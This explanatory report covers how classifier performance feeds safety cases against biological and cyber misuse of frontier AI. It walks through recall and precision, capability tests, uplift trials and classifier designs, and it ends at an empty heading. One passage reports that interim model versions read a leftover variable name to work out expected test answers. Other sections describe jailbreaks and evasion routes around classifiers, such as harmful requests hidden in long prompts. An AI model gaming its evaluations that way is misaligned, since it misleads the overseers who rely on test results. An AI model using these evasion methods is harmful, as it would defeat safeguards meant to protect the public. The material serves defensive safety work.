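# How Classifier Performance Enters Safety Cases for Biological and Cyber Misuse of Frontier AI

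## What is a misuse safety case, and where do classifiers come into it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before releasing one, a company has to decide whether people could use it to make a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, and whether its safeguards, the measures that make such misuse harder, are good enough. One common safeguard is a classifier, a model that checks whether prompts, outputs or the main model's internal activations (the numbers computed on the way to an answer) fall in a prohibited category. Developers publish test scores for these classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, gives the monitoring system a biology score of 94.8%, which means that it caught about 95 of every 100 dangerous biology conversations in a test.

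A classifier's performance figure cannot show on its own whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. Someone also has to find out what the missed conversations would have given away, whether a determined person could get around the classifier, and how much the model adds to what that person could do without it, which is called uplift. A safety case is the document in which a developer uses these answers together to argue that the risk is acceptable.

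Part of the difficulty is that useful knowledge is often dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a model's knowledge of pathogens, which can help people develop vaccines but could also help somebody modify a dangerous pathogen. In security, the standard example is the search for vulnerabilities, which defenders need to repair software and attackers need to break into it. OpenAI lets ordinary users look for flaws in code with GPT-5.6 when a human leads the work, but blocks automated vulnerability research at scale for anyone outside its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users dual-use help that others cannot get. Whether help is allowed therefore depends on the scale of the work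 and on who is asking, even within a single activity.

### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, railways, defence and healthcare adopted them later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The standard defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a particular system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

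The top-level claim in a misuse safety case is that the risk of harm from a particular model, released in a particular way, stays below a stated level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a less than one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the whole deployment period. Neither figure is a recommendation, but for a one-year deployment they differ by a factor of ten thousand, which suggests how open the choice of level is.

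Sub-claims, each narrow enough to check, support the top claim, and evidence supports the sub-claims. The case also has to state its scope, meaning who can use the model, by what route, and with which safeguards running. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so the burden of proof lies with the developer. They also insist that the argument be about results, so a list of good practices the developer has followed is not enough.

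The 95% score belongs at the bottom of this structure. It supports only the sub-claim that the monitor recognises most of the dangerous requests in one test set. To get from there to the top claim, the developer must argue that the test set resembles what malicious users would ask, that such users could not easily evade the monitor, and that whatever gets past it adds too little risk to matter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a full chain of such claims for an imaginary developer.

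Safety engineers object when these intermediate steps are missing. Feakins and colleagues criticize a template for cyber risk, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), because its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Their larger criticism is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, whereas those in older industries follow a system from early design to decommissioning. Aircraft makers, for example, justify a claim of safety by citing decisions made throughout development as well as test results. A case that omits those decisions can become what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the firm already wanted to do.

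Safety cases have critics even in the industries they come from. These critics say that a safety case can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues report this criticism and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

### Inability and mitigation

Two arguments can carry the top claim of a misuse safety case. An inability argument holds that the model cannot help enough to matter, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* adds the important qualification "even absent any safeguards". A mitigation argument grants that the model could help and holds that safeguards prevent it. (Some of the literature uses the word "control" for mitigation.)

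*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, explains how to build the inability argument for cyber risk. Testers first divide the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. They concentrate on the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that fails at easy attacks will very probably fail at hard ones. They then choose proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. A bad score is evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard to get a good one. Clymer and colleagues (2024) therefore want the model to fail even after it has been fine-tuned, or trained further, for those tasks.

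Classifier scores play no part in the argument that a model is unable to cause harm. Shah and colleagues want capability tests to use models whose abilities no safeguard suppresses, because the tests are meant to show the worst the model could do. If the worst is harmless, the classifier's detection rate doesn't affect the risk, since even a classifier that misses every dangerous request lets through nothing useful to an attacker. Detection rates start to matter when the inability argument fails.

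A developer loses the inability argument once it can no longer show that the model is too weak, which may be well before anyone shows that the model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in the argument should fall as test scores approach the level of concern, because nobody can be sure that the tests capture the model's real abilities or that the level is in the right place. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a weaker result than finding that the models could give it.

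Developers mark the change with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as past its "High" threshold in both cybersecurity and the biological and chemical domain, so it needs a mitigation argument in both. It still makes an inability claim as well, because it maintains that the models fall short of "Critical", the next cyber threshold up. Similarly, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' 2025 example argues that its safeguards work against novices on one particular path to harm, and has to claim separately that its assistant cannot add to the risk in any other way. A developer with good classifiers therefore still has to test what its model can do.

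The mitigation argument has much the same form as the inability argument, but it concerns what attackers cannot do rather than what the model cannot do. In Clymer and colleagues' 2024 account, the developer assumes that some users will follow the best strategy available to them. The developer engages a red team, meaning people or programs that attack the safeguards, to try those strategies, and argues from its failure that real attackers would fail too. But the red team may be less skilled or less patient than the attackers it stands in for. Even an excellent red team measures how hard it is to reach the dangerous ability, and Shah and colleagues say that relating this difficulty to overall risk still needs research.

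### Four numbers about a classifier

In a hypothetical example, reviewers read 1,000 conversations and agree that 20 are harmful. A monitor then checks the same conversations.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

*Recall*, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 19 of 20, or 95%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 19 of 68, or about 28%. The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is harmful, 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

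Recall and precision are easy to confuse. In the table, the classifier flags 95% of harmful conversations (its recall), but only 28% of flagged conversations are harmful (its precision). This is because harmless conversations are so numerous that the 5% flagged by mistake outnumber the harmful ones.

Harmful conversations are probably far rarer in real traffic than this. OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, would break its rules on harassment, and attempts at mass harm are presumably rarer. At a base rate of one in 100,000, it takes two million conversations to include the same 20 harmful ones. The monitor still flags 19 of them, so recall stays at 95%. But it also flags 5% of the harmless conversations, which is now 99,999 false alarms, so only about one flag in 5,300 is correct. To get back to a precision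 of 28%, the monitor could flag only one harmless conversation in about 41,000. Many of the people behind those false alarms would be doing ordinary science, and the Frontier Model Forum lists the blocking of legitimate scientific queries among the limitations of automated filters.

The table also depends on reviewers agreeing about what is harmful, which dual use makes doubtful. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test with three groups of biology prompts: benign, dual-use and high-risk. If stricter reviewers moved 30 dual-use conversations from the harmless row to the harmful one, and the monitor had flagged 10 of them, recall would drop from 95% to 58% (29 of 50) and precision would rise to 43% (29 of 68). The monitor and its flags would be unchanged. Recall therefore depends on what the developer's policy counts as harmful as well as on the quality of the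 classifier.

### Jailbreaks and the other layers

All four numbers describe a fixed set of conversations, but someone the monitor blocks can try something else. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. A *universal jailbreak* works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Recall on ordinary test requests is a poor guide to how well the monitor will perform against someone with a universal jailbreak.

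Documents define jailbreaks somewhat differently. In OpenAI's basic jailbreak tests, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the model's refusal training, and the tests leave out classifiers and other production safeguards. Clymer and colleagues (2025) call a jailbreak universal only if anyone could apply it mechanically and the answers are as good as an unrestricted model's. OpenAI's wording would also count a jailbreak that works on many requests but makes the answers much worse. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and costly to find.

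Classifiers are one of several layers of safeguards. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and train models to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers then check inputs, outputs or activations while the model is in use. Over longer periods, developers watch accounts for suspicious patterns and suspend or ban users, and identity checks make it harder for those users to return under another name. Developers may also pay for reports of jailbreaks so they can patch them, and they guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who stole them could remove many of the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum argues for layering in the hope that imperfect safeguards will fail independently of one another. To make independent failure more likely, OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers.

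Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator makes the decision. In practice, the process is less orderly. Before the release of GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute attacked its safeguards and reported their findings to OpenAI, which made the changes and judged them sufficient. SecureBio, another private tester, assessed the biology safeguards after a limited release. Regulators are the most recent group to get involved. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit two such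 requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

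## How do developers decide that a model needs safeguards?

Developers define their capability thresholds by who a model could help and what it could help them do. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The next level, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

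The cyber levels depend more on how much the model can do without human help. A High model removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can, without human guidance, build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) for many hardened systems. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

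Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about its GPT-6 Astra model, says that a model rated Critical also needs stronger safeguards during development, even when only OpenAI's own staff can use it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed its scheme several times. Under earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a model that crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which had separate standards for deployment and security. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of deployment safeguards: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that examine outputs more closely, and procedures for finding and patching jailbreaks. It rewrote the policy in February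 2026. The current thresholds separate known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2), and Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic also publishes reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models, which requires more argument than listing layers of safeguards.

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, likewise mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without mitigation.

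Developers cannot test thresholds like these directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a pathogen. Every test therefore uses a proxy, and some proxies resemble the real task much more closely than others.

### Questions, plans and tasks on a screen

The simplest tests are sets of expert-level questions. OpenAI reasons that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. It therefore uses four question sets on those subjects to test whether a model reaches the High threshold. The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

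| Question set | Cut-off, from experts' scores | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the cut-offs are roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the tacit-knowledge set, OpenAI scored the experts' most common answer to each question and used the total as the cut-off.

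OpenAI adjusts for refusals because it trains its models to refuse some of these questions, which can make them seem to know less than they do. It counts every refusal as a right answer, which gives the highest score the model could have reached. On tacit knowledge, this adjustment alone raises Astra's score from well below the cut-off to well above it.

Astra passes three of the four sets, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three, on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, no longer distinguish between strong models. The best GPT-5.6 model scored lower than the older GPT-5.5 on both, though OpenAI thinks the difference may be noise.

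A low score on questions like these is decent evidence that a model can't help much. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model that can answer an expert's question may not be able to get a beginner through an experiment.

OpenAI tests for the Critical threshold in biology by asking the model to make predictions from laboratory data. One task is to forecast how small changes to a protein will affect its function, using unpublished results. Astra fell short of the cut-off on all four current tests. But OpenAI admits that setting the cut-offs is difficult, and for three of them it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also found that some interim versions of the model had used a variable name in the software for an older test, now retired, to work out how many right answers to expect.

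Some trials test whether a model helps people plan an attack. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The difference between the groups measured uplift. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those from people with Claude 4 models, and Claude Opus 4 in particular, scored much higher and contained substantially fewer critical failures, although they may still have contained a fatal mistake. A similar experiment in 2023 with earlier models had found no significant difference. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

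*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) measured uplift on a broader range of computer-based work. Across eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. If gains this large carried over to the laboratory, it would be very hard to argue that the models are unable to help.

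### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic's first laboratory trial, in 2024, found no evidence of uplift. The participants without Claude also did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had supposed. But the trial had only eight participants, who followed fairly basic protocols, so neither finding is conclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals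 and safety training but no protocols. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers do not explain the result.

The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

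These figures provide no evidence that the models helped people finish. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from the internet-only group's rate, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose to pool all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimate that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit best, but they are also compatible with a small handicap or with more than a doubling of the success rate. There were other hints of a benefit. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without, a difference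 that just missed statistical significance.

How novices use a model probably explains part of the difference between this result and Zhang's fourfold gain. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often supplied incorrect sequences and reagents. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

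A null result from 2025 is not enough to show that the models developers release now need no safeguards. For most of the trial, the available models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The result also depended on how participants used the models. Four in ten of those with language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and people may get better at using these systems while the systems themselves improve. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Anyone who uses it to argue that a newer model needs no safeguards has to show that the newer model, with the tools now available around it, gives no more help than the old ones did. Because the participants were novices, the trial has no direct bearing on OpenAI's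 Critical threshold, which concerns experts.

No later trial on this scale appears to have been published by October 2026. An account by one of the trial's authors, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, helps to explain why (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The author proposes running separate trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests are still a good guide. This would work only where a developer can tighten the safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

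According to METR, the trial still led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would associate it with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Cyber challenges and simulated attacks

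Cyber tests can resemble real attacks more closely, because a model can attack real software in an isolated laboratory without harming anyone. Many cyber tests are much simpler, however. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of the capture-the-flag exercises in OpenAI's set, which OpenAI has since retired because it no longer distinguishes between strong models.

Another problem with tests built on known flaws is that the model may remember them. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. In one case, however, it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had given it and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI then compiled 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol on these, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws in the process.

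A model that can exploit one flaw may still be unable to carry an attack through a whole network. To test this, the UK's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks step by step. OpenAI reports the Institute's results for Sol on two of them. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Sol finished in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. The other range, Doing Life, has extra protection such as antivirus software on every machine. Sol never completed it, but got as far as step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

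The Institute judged that Sol can attack at least small, weakly secured company networks that nobody is actively defending, if it already has access to the network and someone directs it to attack. The Institute cautioned that its ranges are much smaller and simpler than real company networks. Success on a range is therefore good evidence that a model can link the steps of an attack, but much weaker evidence that it would get past an active security team.

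In the most realistic tests of Astra, OpenAI's specialists gave it the source code of two real products hardened against attack, a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The specialists supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in no more than 12 hours. In OpenAI's earlier tests on hardened software, Sol had found promising flaws but never turned them into a complete attack.

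On this evidence, together with the benchmarks, OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. This took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes successful attacks on two in its own tests. Irregular, a private security laboratory that also tested Astra, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two organisations may define "hardened" differently. Testers still saw Astra break into real products, which is more direct evidence than any biology test has produced.

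### Safeguards as a precaution

In biology, developers have mostly acted because they could not rule out the danger. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that summer with GPT-5 and with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. More than a year later, OpenAI rates Astra as High in biology, again as a precaution, and says that further wet-lab studies might change that conclusion.

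Astra's cyber rating differs from a precautionary rating because OpenAI says that the model has the dangerous ability. When a rating is precautionary, a person who defeats the safeguards might gain little, so there may be a further margin of safety, of unknown size. OpenAI can't count on that margin for Astra's cyber abilities, so when it estimates risk for the safety case, it has to assume that a successful jailbreak gives the attacker something valuable.

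Even before release, the Critical rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and launch while it strengthened its protections. These also had to cover harmful actions that the model might take without a malicious user. OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored all use of the model with tools, and paused any internal work that did not yet meet the new rules.

The wet-lab trial supports the objection that capability tests are poor proxies for real attacks. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In the trial a few months later, novices who could use o3 and competing models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory sequence than novices who could not. The same objection applies to cyber ranges that are simpler than any real network.

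The usual reply is that developers use the tests to set a conservative starting point. A test that only decides whether to switch safeguards on need not predict real attacks accurately, as long as it errs mostly on the side of caution. Unneeded safeguards still do some harm, because classifiers block some legitimate scientific questions. But good classifiers probably take months to build, according to the METR publication, so a developer that waits for a trial to prove the danger will not have them ready in time. Using classifiers early also gives the developer a chance to reduce false alarms.

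This reply is convincing when developers use a test to justify adding safeguards, but much weaker when they use one to justify leaving safeguards out, which they also do. OpenAI keeps Astra below Critical in biology because of the four prediction tests, although it considers at least one of them less directly relevant to the threat than the problem that test stands in for. OpenAI also says that its evaluations show only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a score below the cut-off is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The result may also not hold for the next model. OpenAI judged in July 2026 that Sol was below Critical in cyber, and by September it had released a model that reached Critical.

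## How do the classifiers work, and what do they block?

Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to cause harm, it has to explain what prevents malicious users from getting harmful answers. OpenAI describes largely the same safeguards for GPT-5.6 and Astra. Suppose a user asks Astra why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might ask this in the same words, and OpenAI lists this kind of troubleshooting among the dual-use help it restricts.

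### One request through OpenAI's safeguards

The first safeguard applied to the request is Astra's own training, in which OpenAI teaches it not to produce biological, chemical or cyber content that its policies forbid. Since GPT-5, this training has focused more on whether the answer is safe and less on guessing what the user intends. OpenAI thinks that simply choosing between answering and refusing works badly for dual-use requests, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. Astra might therefore explain in broad terms why such experiments fail but leave out the specific fixes.

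OpenAI tests this training with the classifiers switched off, on biology prompts that it sorts into severe, dual-use and benign.

| Model | Severe prompts handled safely | Dual-use prompts handled safely | Benign prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

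The share of harmless prompts wrongly refused fell from about 30% with GPT-5.4 to about 1% with Sol, while the share of severe prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. Astra is much safer than Sol but refuses slightly more harmless prompts.

While Astra writes its answer, activation classifiers monitor the model's activations for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The pause prevents the user from reading possibly harmful text before the check is finished. OpenAI reserves this system for higher-risk uses, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, doesn't have it. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one, and good results on Sol are only weak evidence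 about Astra.

Every conversation also goes through a two-tier monitor. The first tier is a fast topical classifier, which only checks whether the content relates to one of the protected subjects. It would flag the question about the failing virus experiment, and probably a student's essay on influenza too. Astra has more than one topical classifier, some of which read activations, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second tier.

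The second tier, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, is a language model specially trained to determine where the answer falls in OpenAI's threat taxonomy, a classification of dangerous content. It blocks the answer if the category is high-risk. It should allow the student's essay but block detailed help with the virus experiment, unless the user belongs to a programme for vetted biologists.

OpenAI uses the monitor to restrict some dual-use help that it has not trained the model to refuse. The model will try to answer requests for this help, so the monitor has to catch them. These requests therefore face fewer layers of protection than a list of the safeguards suggests.

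### Why a cheap check comes before an expensive one

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that monitoring every conversation with a language model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of serving users. Developers therefore use a cheap classifier to select which conversations to send to the more expensive model.

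The first classifier uses little compute, and its misses matter much more than its false alarms. Flagging a harmless conversation only triggers a check by a second, more compute-intensive classifier, which the user probably never notices, but a harmful conversation that the first classifier passes gets no second check. The developer therefore sets the first classifier to flag generously, which gives high recall and poor precision. The second classifier needs much better precision because its false alarms interrupt users.

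*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports results from running Anthropic's current system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage, which uses little compute, sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second check, and the whole system refused 0.05%. If the first stage had blocked everything it flagged, users would have seen about 110 times as many refusals.

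The arrangement also caps recall. If a first classifier that uses little compute flags 98% of harmful conversations, and a second that uses more compute flags 95% of those, together they catch about 93%. Improving the second classifier can't recover the 2% that the first one missed.

OpenAI's low-compute first stage identifies a conversation's subject, while Anthropic's tries to detect jailbreak attempts directly. A subject is probably easier to recognise than an attack, but OpenAI's approach will also send many innocent biology and security conversations to the reasoner.

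### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic begins with a written list of what a model may and may not produce, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons. The allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers found that spelling out the allowed content was essential for keeping unnecessary refusals down.

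Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training data. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests that cover both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. It also has a model generate new attacks, and mixes in harmless material from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the lists and generate new data without waiting for examples of real misuse.

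In 2025, Anthropic used this data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

A classifier's flag is useful only if the rest of the system acts on it promptly. When Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, an engineering fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the content. Measuring the classifier's recall in isolation would not have revealed this fault.

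The improved 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues report this figure as an increase over the unguarded model's refusals, though Cunningham and colleagues later call it a refusal rate.

That figure is for a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. With a broader constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. A developer can therefore reduce refusals by narrowing its policy, without improving its classifiers.

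### What changed in January 2026

When separate classifiers read the prompt and the answer, testers found attacks in which the answer looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. The existing input classifier did this job well, so they did not need to train a new one. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the cost of the safeguards rose by 50%.

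They then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of a more accurate one, and sent only about 10% of traffic to the second. Along with newer models and better engineering, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier. About 77% of the remaining cost came from the small classifier, because it had to process all the traffic.

The final version therefore screens traffic with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

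The probe's training labels describe whole exchanges, and many harmful exchanges begin innocently, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give high scores to those innocent openings. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the places where the probe's score was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

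final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the separate classifier work better together than either does alone, apparently because they make somewhat different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This is useful evidence for a safety case because developers often hope that their layers fail independently and seldom measure whether they do. But it does not show full independence, so the pair's miss rate can't be calculated by multiplying the two individual miss rates.

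Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own version of the previous generation:

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

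Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the final design's compute overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop, based on comparing the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But the 0.38% is an increase in the refusal rate, measured on different traffic with different classifiers. Compared with the previous generation in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% also includes correct refusals, so the share of harmless queries that the system refuses may be lower than that.

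### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect cyber misuse by reading the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt. They did not study probes on the model's answers. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

Unlike Anthropic's, their cascade lets the probe decide the clearest cases alone. It allows prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model, around 8% of all prompts in one arrangement. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error are wide.

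The main difficulty was that probes that worked on short prompts failed on long ones. Kramár and colleagues hid attack requests in prompts filled with computer code, similar to harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because a short request barely changes the average over such a long prompt. The design they chose, which uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, missed 3%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. A detection rate measured on short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

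The two companies also disagree about how well probes protect against a determined attacker. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. They studied a different model and domain, so both may be right, but a safety case should not assume that a classifier is hard to fool just because it reads activations.

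### Where the policy draws the line

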